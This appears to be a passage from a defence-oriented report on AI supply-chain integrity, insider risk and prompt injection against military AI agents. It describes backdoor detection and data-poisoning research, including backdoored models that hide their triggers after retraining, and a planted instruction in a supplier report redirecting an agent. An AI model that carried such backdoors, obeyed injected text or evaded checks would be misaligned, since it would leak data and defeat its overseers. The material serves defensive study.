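The perfect score for large language models seems to conflict with the report's summary, which describes them as "a security crisis" and an unsolved challenge. The main reason for caution is that the test set contained only 12 models. If six were clean, a detector that cleared all six could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. The winning team also tried its method on 125 language models, including the 12, and averaged 0.98. But the method looks for a fixed sentence that the backdoor makes the model produce, so it would probably have more trouble with a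 backdoor that made an intelligence summary subtly less accurate.

Weaker backdoors were also harder to find in language models. The testers took four detectors that had scored 1.00 on the original set and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably than the contest rules required. Scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection. An adversary who can present the trigger many times can still find an unreliable backdoor useful.

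Detectors often did worse on models from a different round, even when the task was the same. Many were sensitive to routine training choices, such as how fast a model learned. Reese and colleagues also found that clean models develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An adversary could exploit such a shortcut without having planted it, so an alarm may indicate a real danger even when nobody has tampered with the model.

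### How little poisoned data is enough

Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that 250 malicious documents could backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). The number needed stayed roughly the same even though larger models learn from far more text. An attacker therefore does not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which many people had assumed was necessary.

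Filtering training data gives only limited protection against poisoning. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 250,000 for 250 to survive. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, those 250,000 documents would make up only about 0.0003% of the training text.

The main experiment behind the 250-document result implanted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, and it is not clear that a complex behaviour would need as few documents. An outsider who posts poisoned text on the internet also can't be sure that a developer will collect it or that its effect will survive later training.

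The risk is more immediate when an organisation adapts a finished model to its own work, a step called fine-tuning, because this usually takes far less data than the original training. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on about 4,000 examples of customer-service work for a shop. With 100 poisoned examples, the agent leaked private data in 97% of tests that included the trigger. With 80 the rate was 1%, and with 40 it was zero. An auditor can't know in advance how many poisoned examples it takes to reach this threshold. One lapse, such as adding an unchecked downloaded dataset, could expose a military unit that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its own reports.

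The poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as agents trained on clean data, and much better than the original model, so developers would have had a good reason to adopt them. An attacker did not always need access to the training data. In another experiment, the researchers placed malicious instructions on web pages that a "teacher" agent visited while it collected examples. Those examples made up 2.3% of the data for a second agent, which then obeyed the same instructions in 92% of tests.

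Four AI models that screen data for harmful content caught only 0% to 8% of the examples the researchers had planted directly. The model that caught the most in the shop data also flagged more than half of the harmless examples in that data, because they contained details such as addresses and card numbers. Banerjee and Aarne describe a separate attack in which an AI reviewer failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

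### Records, signatures and control of the data

The first check establishes where the model came from. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) includes data sources, labelling, software, weights, fine-tuning, hardware and update channels in the AI supply chain. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) should record all of these. For a vehicle classifier, it would name the original model and its version, each set of images with its source and date, the firm that labelled them, and every later round of training.

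If staff discover that a set of images was poisoned, they can use the AIBOM to find every model trained on it. Like an SBOM, the AIBOM depends on the supplier's honesty, and it cannot show that an image set is clean. Many developers also do not know everything that went into the model they started from.

Staff should also record a hash of the approved weights and regularly compare it with the model in use. A mismatch shows that someone has replaced or edited the file. As with signed software, a match proves only that the file has not changed since approval, so this check will not detect a backdoor introduced during training. Checking weights during training is harder because they change constantly. Banerjee and Aarne recommend saving signed copies at intervals, although storing every training step would take an impractical amount of space.

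Training data needs the same protection. Staff can keep the approved version in storage that prevents later edits, and require two people to approve any addition. They should also log every change and record which model generated any artificial examples. Even well-known public datasets need these precautions, because some are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the files. Reese and colleagues describe research showing that an attacker could buy an expired address and replace the images stored there.

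Staff can test a filter by planting examples that it should reject. If it lets them through, it is faulty or someone has weakened it. Rejecting them shows only that the filter recognises known kinds of poisoned data.

### Inspecting the finished model

Weight inspection looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. Inspectors usually need a reference set of clean and backdoored models of the same type. The method is fast and does not require guessing the trigger, but TrojAI's teams found that it became less accurate as models grew.

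The choice of reference data also matters. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags tasks that make unusual use of those changes. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless airline customer service tasks and all harmless web browsing tasks. The researchers had given it ordinary examples that differed from the agent's real work, so it flagged that work as abnormal. Such a detector would be useless to a busy operations centre unless staff could give it representative examples.

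In experiments reviewed by Reese and colleagues, targeted edits to a model's weights added a backdoor and barely affected ordinary performance. Banerjee and Aarne think direct edits to weights are fairly easy to spot, because crude changes such as adding random noise make the model suddenly worse. That reasoning only covers edits that damage the model. Comparing the model's hash with that of a reference copy would catch both kinds of edit, provided that the reference copy is sound.

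Trigger search was probably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially for larger models. For an image classifier, the search might look for the smallest patch that makes nearly every picture come out as "civilian lorry". If a tiny patch is enough, the result is suspicious and the inspector can study the patch as a possible trigger. The search takes a lot of computing time and generally relies on the trigger being small and consistent. It can miss a trigger that is an abstract idea, a combination of conditions or a pattern of movement, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean.

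Another method is to give the same inputs to models that different teams trained on different data, and compare the outputs. If two vehicle classifiers disagree on 500 of 10,000 images from recent flights, analysts can examine those 500, and a painted pattern that recurs among them would be a strong lead. The comparison works only on images that contain the trigger, so field data is more useful than an old test set. It fails if both suppliers started from the same poisoned model or dataset. If only one model is available, inspectors can train "student" copies to imitate it and look for unusual differences, an approach with which TrojAI researchers had some success.

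Inspectors also have to examine the exact version that will go into service. Engineers often compress a model to fit on a drone or other small device, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression itself activated the hidden behaviour. A model could therefore pass inspection at full size and still show the behaviour once compressed.

### Repairing a suspect model

The simplest way to repair a backdoored model is to fine-tune it on data known to be clean, but this can leave the backdoor almost untouched. Boisvert and colleagues found that the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. They also tried rewarding the agent for completing its tasks. Its task success rose by about 10 percentage points, but the attack success rate stayed above 99%, because the agent could leak data and still finish the task, so leaking did not reduce its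 reward.

Engineers can also prune a model by removing the connections that seem to carry the hidden behaviour. The Norwegian repair was a precise form of pruning and did little harm, but the researchers already had examples of the trigger. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, a simple version of pruning left triggers working 24% of the time. It also reduced the accuracy of models that had never contained a backdoor to 51%.

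A more elaborate TrojAI method, which corrects a model's internal signals as the model runs, cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or above. But its developers trained it on many models with known backdoors, and a military buyer may not have a similar set. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure it is gone.

Some repairs may make detection harder. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained language models to stop misbehaving, and some of the models became better at recognising their triggers. Those models then behaved well in more tests but kept the backdoor. For an important system, it is safer to return to a version from before the suspected tampering and retrain it on checked data. A repaired model may be good enough for tasks where a person reviews every result.

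### Watching the model in use

Høyheim and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that no one can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Operators therefore need to limit what a compromised model could do. Thapa and colleagues recommend narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval for important steps and a way to restore an earlier version.

Monitoring may let defenders notice a trigger the first time someone uses it. Staff can log the model's inputs and outputs, compare a sample with human judgements, and set alerts for inputs that resemble a suspected trigger. But if a trigger makes the model miss a tank or an intrusion, no alarm sounds, and monitoring will reveal the failure only if another source, such as a radar or a conventional intrusion detector, reports what the model missed.

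These controls slow work down and need people who can judge the answers. If an adversary uses the trigger five times, analysts who review a random 2% of outputs have slightly less than a 10% chance of reviewing any of the five affected outputs. It is better to concentrate reviews on cases where the sources disagree or an error would do the most harm.

### Jobs that let one person tamper alone

Outsiders can poison public data, but most tampering with fine-tuning data requires someone inside the organisation. The table lists jobs in a typical AI project and ways to stop anyone from making a harmful change alone.

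| Job | What one person could do | How to divide the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or labelling data | Add or mislabel examples | Someone else approves additions and relabels a random sample |
| Maintaining data filters | Let a certain kind of poison through | Another team plants test examples |
| Fine-tuning the model | Train in a hidden behaviour | Another engineer repeats the run from approved data |
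| Testing the model | Leave out a revealing test | A separate team keeps its own secret tests |
| Releasing the model | Substitute different weights | Two people approve, and a third compares the hash |
| Managing the project | Order staff to skip a check | Nobody can approve their own exception or edit the log |

Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers are also a risk because they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention.

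A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a second approver can help. Suppose 20 people can each change a model alone, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to sabotage it, so the chance of an attempt is about 2% a year. If every change needs two people and the reviewer always recognises sabotage, only a conspiracy can succeed. If people act independently, the chance that both members of any of the 190 possible pairs are saboteurs is about 0.02% a year. But if reviewers approve 30% of harmful changes without reading them properly, the chance of successful sabotage rises to about 0.6% a year, roughly 30 times the risk from conspiracy alone.

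Even careful reviewers can miss poisoned examples that look harmless. Repeating the training run from an approved copy of the data would expose an engineer who had secretly added examples, but it would not help if the approved data already contained poisoned ones. Repeating a run exactly is also difficult because training normally involves some randomness.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the data filter among several teams so that no single insider knows how to evade all of it. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may produce worse filters and leaves a few people with unusual power. A military unit with three AI specialists can't fill six separate roles, but at a minimum, whoever fine-tunes the model should not be the only person who tests it and approves its release.

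### How likely is sabotage?

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack the integrity of an advanced AI system, because they have the motive, money and experience. They rate insiders as moderately likely to do so. They think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, and that ordinary criminals have easier ways to make money. These ratings are judgements, because there are too few cases to calculate a rate.

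Researchers also disagree about whether such attacks have begun. Banerjee and Aarne say they have, citing a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that later became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. But Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an attack, since Pliny was a researcher demonstrating a weakness, not a hostile organisation.

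Most of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues describe involve theft of AI secrets. In the case closest to sabotage, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, allegedly disrupted a model's training by altering code. Little information about the incident is public, and none of it suggests a hidden trigger.

No backdoor in a military AI model is publicly known. This is only weak evidence of safety, because an untriggered backdoor leaves few signs, the best detectors miss some backdoors, and armed forces have reasons to keep a discovery secret. But an adversary may not need a backdoor. Smith and Ingram point out that once attackers have access to a system, conventional cyber attacks on its AI components are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that academics study. For example, an intruder who controls the computer that displays a classifier's results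 can change them.

The checks that take little effort are worth running on every model because they also catch accidents and ordinary intrusions. A program that forecasts demand for spare parts may need only an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a hash comparison and a second approver. A model that helps select targets also justifies a trigger search, a comparison with an independently trained model, and a check of its output against readings from a separate sensor.

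## Manage the people who have access

A second approver protects an AI model only if both approvers can be trusted with their access and someone would notice if either began to misuse it. An insider-risk programme is the set of rules, records and staff that an organisation uses to decide who gets access, monitor how they use it and take it away. It has to deal with a few malicious insiders and many more careless or deceived ones, and measures aimed at one group can backfire with the other. For example, close monitoring may deter a spy, but it can make a technician less willing to admit to plugging in the wrong memory stick.

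### The US programme

President Barack Obama set up the US programme in October 2011 through Executive Order 13587. The year before, the soldier Chelsea Manning had given hundreds of thousands of classified reports and cables to WikiLeaks. The order, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces, covers every federal agency that uses classified networks, along with its contractors. Minimum standards followed in November 2012. They require each agency to:

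- appoint a senior official and a central team with access to security, personnel, counterintelligence and computer records;
- monitor what users do on all classified networks, and tell them so;
- train people with clearances within 30 days of their start, and every year after that;
- give staff a secure electronic way to report concerns;
- consult lawyers and civil-liberties officials about how the programme works.

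The central team matters because each office usually knows only some of the facts about a person. The computer department may know that someone prints a lot at night, the personnel office that they were reprimanded, and the security office that they took an unusual foreign trip, but none of these facts means much by itself.

The programme also aims to deal with threats before they reach a critical point, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force (2017), which the order created. A sergeant with gambling debts, for example, may need financial help and a temporary change of duties more than an investigation.

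The armed services still have not fully met requirements that are well over a decade old. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon must do better to safeguard public information, GAO warns* reports that the audit office told the Army, Navy and Air Force to carry out insider-threat assessments that existing rules already required. According to Lotshaw (2026), in *GAO Urges DOD To Boost Risk Management At Agency*, the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' handling of classified information recorded more than 800 security violations among them in a year. We cannot tell from that total how many involved a malicious insider.

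### Vetting in the United States and Britain

Before someone gets a clearance, investigators check their jobs, finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and an official decides whether the risk is acceptable. US agencies traditionally repeated the investigation every five or ten years, so a clearance holder could run up large debts in between without anyone noticing. Continuous vetting, part of a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, automatically checks criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's service and alerts an analyst to anything new.

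Britain relies more on people who know the employee. For the most sensitive posts, a vetting officer interviews the applicant at length about money, relationships and private life. The employee and their line manager then complete a security appraisal every year. British vetting does not routinely use polygraph tests, though several US intelligence agencies do.

Automated checks can find a hidden debt but not a growing grievance. A manager may notice the grievance months before it shows up in any record, but may not report it because they want to protect a colleague or avoid the paperwork. An armed force can use both methods if managers' concerns go to the same team as the automated alerts.

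### Snowden: an administrator with too much reach

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes in detail how he gathered them and puts the number of documents he removed at more than 1.5 million.

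According to the committee, he needed no advanced computer skills. He used bulk-downloading tools already available to administrators, searched other employees' personal network drives and asked several colleagues for their credentials. His copying set off no alerts because his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. A fellow administrator noticed that his personal drive was unusually full but accepted an explanation that fitted his duties.

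Vetting had also missed information about Snowden. The NSA checked his record in a shared clearance database about three weeks before a new entry appeared, and the database did not send an alert when it was added. In 2011 the investigators who renewed his clearance did not speak to his former supervisors at the CIA, and they obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

Parts of this account are disputed. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics deny the committee's conclusions, and Snowden has said he never stole passwords or tricked colleagues. But an administrator who can read everyone's files has too much access, whatever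 his motives and however he obtained any extra credentials.

Snowden had the kind of access a saboteur would want. In June 2012 he installed a software patch that accidentally crashed a group of classified servers and cut off network access for several NSA sites. There is no public evidence that he planted an implant.

### Least privilege and two-person rules

Under least privilege, each account can do only what its holder's job requires. An administrator may need to restart a server or move an encrypted file, but not to read the data inside. Powerful rights can also expire after a few hours, so the administrator has to request them again for the next job.

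After the leaks, the NSA began 40 security measures under the name Secure-the-Net. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of them in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The office found that the NSA had fully or partly carried out four, including a tiered system that limited administrators' rights according to their tasks.

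The NSA had less success in reducing the number of people with powerful access, because it did not know how many there were. Officials had kept the count on a spreadsheet that they could no longer produce. They removed some users' rights and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found the same pattern among staff authorised to move data on removable media. The NSA had still recorded both reductions as complete.

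The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently, that no single measure could remove the risk, and that its overall progress was "a good news story". Urgency explains why it did not plan carefully in the first weeks, but without a reliable starting count, nobody could tell whether the measures had reduced the number of people able to do what Snowden did. A commander can avoid this problem by listing every privileged account and its owner before deciding which to remove.

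A two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a dangerous action alone. US communications-security rules apply it to top-secret encryption keys, which two authorised people must handle together. The rule is meant to guard against people like the Navy spy John Walker, who sold key material to the Soviet Union for years, beginning in the late 1960s, and helped the Soviets read naval messages. Organisations can also require a second person to approve administrators' changes to computer systems and changes to AI models.

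A two-person rule works only if it is implemented carefully. The NSA introduced two-person access to its data centres, but auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The second person also has to understand what the first is doing, and many of Microsoft's digital escorts did not. A small crew may not have two qualified people awake at night. In an emergency, the system can let one person act alone if it immediately alerts someone elsewhere and keeps a record that the person acting cannot edit.

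Dividing control also protects against an administrator who refuses to cooperate. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco's government administrative control over parts of its network. At least two people should therefore be able to recover any important system.

### Teixeira: supervisors who saw the warnings

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He shared top-secret information, including intelligence on Russia's war in Ukraine, with other users of the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

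His supervisors had seen warning signs months earlier. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and a supervisor told him to stop. The next month, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, supervisors ordered him to stop exploring intelligence that he did not need for his job. In January 2023 a colleague saw him looking at such material again, but he kept his access.

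An Air Force investigation concluded that people in the unit had failed to act properly on what they knew, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. It found no evidence that the leaker's supervisors knew about the leaks. Some of the people who knew most about his behaviour had withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. Investigators thought a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leaks by several months.

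The unit had also made it unclear what he was allowed to read. It encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work, which made it harder to challenge someone who showed too much interest. Small night crews could print classified documents with little supervision. DISA's *Insider Threat Job Aid* advises leaders to balance information sharing with strict enforcement of "need-to-know", the rule that a clearance alone does not entitle someone to read a document.

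The Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). Those penalties may encourage other supervisors to report, but they don't address the fear that a report will prompt an overreaction. A unit can reduce that fear by letting staff raise concerns directly with the insider-risk team and by keeping the first response modest. For example, Teixeira's unit could have restricted his access to intelligence reports for a week while the team asked why he wanted them.

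More monitoring software might have caught Snowden, whose colleagues mostly saw nothing unusual. Colleagues in Teixeira's unit had already noticed his behaviour but responded inadequately. Both men took information out, and there is no public evidence that either installed an implant. But a person who can copy secrets unnoticed for months may also have had time to install one, so investigators should check the systems a leaker could have changed as well as the files the leaker read.

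### Removing access

An organisation should remove access when someone changes jobs as well as when they leave. Otherwise a technician who has held five posts may keep the rights from all of them. On a person's last day, staff need to close their accounts, collect badges and devices, and change shared passwords and any encryption keys the person could have copied. Contractors are easy to miss because their employer may know about a departure before the military does.

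The timing of access removal matters most when the departure is hostile. In December 2025 US prosecutors alleged that twin brothers had deleted about 96 databases of government information after a federal contractor fired them both during an online meeting that February. The company had cut off one brother's access, but the other's account still worked. Both men had earlier convictions for computer crimes. If the allegations are correct, vetting should have raised doubts about hiring them, and closing both accounts before the meeting would have prevented the damage.

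### What training does for careless users

Training is the usual remedy for lapses. The best evidence on whether it works comes from a civilian hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial there in which 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails, imitations of messages that try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. Employees in four groups saw training material if they clicked, while those in a control group saw only an error page.

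The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than the control group. How recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference. The content of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, so dismissing or retraining a few gullible people would not have solved the problem.

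The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were later 19% less likely to click than those who started one but did not finish. This might mean that good training works, or that conscientious employees are more likely to finish it.

Many earlier studies found larger benefits, but they often used volunteers in laboratories or had no control group. Ho and colleagues also describe a 15-month trial with 14,000 company employees in which the trained group did worse than the untrained one. Their own trial is limited because it covered one organisation, measured clicks instead of stolen passwords, and did not test whether training made people report suspicious emails sooner.

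There is less evidence from the military. In a 2004 exercise at West Point, the US Army's academy, an instructor emailed 512 cadets in the name of a fictitious colonel, and about 80% clicked the link in the email. Most first-year cadets clicked it despite four hours of computer-security teaching. The exercise is old and had no control group, but it suggests that the habit of obeying a senior officer can override training in caution. In September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require cybersecurity training less often. Judging by the hospital evidence, this will probably make little difference to how many people fall for phishing.

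Training that lowers each person's chance of clicking by 1.7 percentage points does little against an attacker who needs only one click. Suppose the attacker emails 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training reduces each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%.

### Designs that prevent the lapse

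Ho and colleagues think technical measures may be a better investment for an organisation with limited money. They mention hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. A well-designed hardware key produces a response that works only for the real site, so an employee who believes a fake login page still can't give the attacker a usable login.

| Lapse | What training asks people to do | Design that prevents it | What can still go wrong |
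|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a password on a fake site | Recognise the fake | Hardware key that responds only to the real site | The email delivers malicious code instead |
| Using an unknown memory stick | Refuse it | No usable port | Someone reopens the port for urgent work |
| Sending a classified file to the wrong person | Check the address | Network that delivers only to cleared accounts | Someone photographs or retypes the file |
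| Using an old encryption key | Replace it on schedule | Equipment that rejects expired keys | A unit without the new key loses contact |

These designs work even when people are tired, rushed or deceived. But they are also inconvenient, and people may get around them, as the chiefs on USS Manchester did when they installed their own internet connection. Designers therefore need to provide an approved way to do the job. For example, a unit is more likely to follow a ban on memory sticks if it has another way to move maps.

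Training is still necessary for judgements that machines cannot make. It can teach a guard to question an unfamiliar visitor, or an operator to recognise a false order. It should also teach everyone whom to call after a mistake, because the next step depends on someone knowing about it.

### Why most alarms are false

User-monitoring software compares people's behaviour with a set of rules or with their normal habits. It might flag someone who downloads 50 times as many files as usual or logs in at 3 a.m. Because malicious insiders are rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people.

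Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 users are malicious. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces

0.90 × 100 = 90 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct. If each alarm takes two hours to review, the work will occupy about 11 analysts for a year. If the detector runs every month and its errors are different each time, it will produce about 120,000 false alarms a year.

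An organization could add a second check with the same accuracy and apply it only to people the detector has flagged. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the second reduces the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100, but it also misses nine of the 90 malicious users.

| Checks | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
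| Detector and an independent check | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Detector and a check that repeats 30% of its false alarms | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

As with other defences, a second detector helps most when it is independent of the first. If the first flags large downloads, a second that flags a full disk will wrongly flag many of the same hard-working administrators. A better second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether the person had a task that required those files. Maybury's *Detecting Malicious Insiders in Military Networks*, a summary of research at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, also stresses the context of a user's actions and evidence from outside the computer system. Context can be hard to interpret, however. Snowden's duties provided an innocent explanation for his downloads.

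Least privilege helps here too. If only 10,000 people have powerful access and ten of them are malicious, a rate ten times higher than in the whole population, the same detector would produce nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of the alarms would be right. The analysts could review every alarm in a few weeks, though they would miss anyone outside that group.

Even after two independent checks, more than half of the people flagged are innocent. So an alarm alone can justify a quiet look at the records or a temporary limit on downloads, but not an accusation.

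### How much monitoring is too much?

The case for heavy monitoring is that a malicious insider has already passed vetting and has a legitimate login, so their behaviour may be the only remaining clue. Detailed logs also help investigators find out what the person took or changed. In a system that controls weapons, one missed saboteur could do far more harm than many unnecessary reviews.

But monitoring also creates risks. A central file of everyone's debts, travel and disciplinary problems would be valuable to a foreign spy service, as the personnel records stolen from the Office of Personnel Management were. The people who run the monitoring can misuse it, and Maybury notes that designers have to balance the need to combine audit data against the need to protect it from abuse. The US standards restrict these records to staff who need them for their work. Two-person rules should apply to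 those staff as well.

Monitoring can also make people afraid to report wrongdoing. Executive Order 13587 bars the bodies it created from trying to detect or deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, but this helps only if staff believe it. If they think a complaint to an inspector general will put them on a watch list, they may stay silent or go to a journalist.

For preventing implants, the most important practical drawback of harsh punishment is that it can lead staff to hide mistakes. Suppose a unit has 20 lapses a year and staff report 80% of them, so four stay hidden. If harsh punishment cuts reporting to 40%, 12 stay hidden. To get back to four, the punishment would have to prevent about two-thirds of all lapses. These numbers are invented, but none of the training results described above comes close to a two-thirds reduction.

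One model is the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for US pilots and other aviation staff since the 1970s. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation was a crime. The reports reveal hazards that would otherwise become known only after an accident.

Protection for honest mistakes should be kept but limited, because a malicious insider could disguise sabotage as a mistake, and commanders may worry that people will become careless if nothing happens to them. Investigators can still examine the computer, compare the person's account with the logs and look for a pattern. Concealment should remain punishable, and the same rules should apply to senior people, including a defence secretary who discusses air strikes on a personal phone.

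A technician who plugs in an unapproved memory stick and calls the security desk ten minutes later should face no penalty for a first mistake. The desk can disconnect the computer while any infection is still confined to it. If five technicians report the same mistake in a month, the commander should find out why they needed the sticks.

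## Decide what access AI agents may have

An AI agent that follows a hostile instruction in a document will usually carry on working because it cannot reliably recognise the instruction as hostile, whereas a technician who plugs in the wrong memory stick can realise the mistake and call the security desk.

AI agents belong in an insider-risk assessment, even though the Pentagon defines insiders only as people. An agent with a login can reach data and controls that outsiders can't. It also reads emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote, and it often acts with its user's full authority. People can't review its actions fast enough to keep up. If an agent acts every two seconds and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each action, reviewing that one agent would take 15 people.

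Some parts of the usual assessment do not apply to agents. An agent has no debts or foreign contacts to investigate, and the threat of prison won't deter it. Agents are also more likely than people to fail together, because a malicious instruction that works on one agent may work on every other agent built on the same model.

### How a document can redirect an agent

Conventional computers can use hardware to keep a program's instructions separate from its data. Language models have no such barrier, according to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. A model reads its orders and documents as a single stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell a command it should obey from text it should only process. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this weakness.

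Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent to summarise a supplier's delivery report. Someone has added a line to the report telling the agent to look up the unit's other orders and include them in its reply to the supplier. The agent may do so, using the officer's access. The file contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to find. In terms of the six stages of a compromise, the text gets in with the report, "runs" when the agent reads it, and may spread through the agent's own accounts.

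Hostile text can affect an AI agent long after an attacker plants it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 distinct attacks on agents. Thirty-four poisoned an agent's memory or its reference documents, and 31 of those took effect only when the agent retrieved the poisoned material, which could be during a different task. A check of one conversation can miss such an attack. Hostile text can also arrive in a message from another agent, or in the description of a software tool that the agent is considering.

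The logistics officer in this example has broken a rule only if the unit restricts which files an agent may open. Under such a rule, opening an outside file with a powerful agent is a lapse, much like using an unknown memory stick. Staff will commit that lapse often because the agent's purpose is to read files.

Even a small risk adds up across a large force. Suppose 500,000 people each have an agent open ten documents a day, one document in a million contains hostile text, and the text works one time in ten. Agents would then open five hostile documents a day, and one attack would succeed about every two days. These numbers are invented, but such attacks could succeed without anyone being careless.

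Filters and warnings offer limited protection. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bypassed 12 published defences with success rates above 90%. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source proposed a specific safeguard against a specific attack. Researchers had directly tested 278 of these pairings, and the reviewers rated the protection as strong in only 32. These ratings are judgements about published research and do not show how often attacks succeed against agents in service. They are still a good reason to assume that some hostile text will get through, and to limit what a redirected agent could do.

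### Adoption in late 2026

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, opened in December 2025 and offers Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department announced two more commercial models, Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). ChatGPT went through months of security testing first (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The military version can handle controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026).

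Officials have given inconsistent figures for the number of GenAI.mil users. The total was almost 1.7 million by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million used AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Within two days, another report cited a different official for a figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The total number of users cannot be lower than the number in one week, so Mazol may have been repeating the July figure.

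Personnel had built 100,000 agents on the platform by the spring, though nobody has said how many are still in use. Mazol said the department would extend advanced commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks, and to special access programmes, which have even tighter limits on who may know about them.

Army Cyber Command is building agents to operate the Army's networks and search them for intruders. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people. By October the task force had planned an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Each agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated test system. People check its work and retrain it, then gradually let it operate on the Army's part of the Pentagon network.

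Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator", loosens its restrictions as it learns, and has not seen one stray so far. That record is encouraging, but Eubank did not say how many tasks it covers. If agents had completed 1,000 tasks without straying, the true rate of straying could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 tasks a month, that would mean up to 30 incidents a month. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence of how an agent will respond to a document that an enemy wrote to manipulate it.

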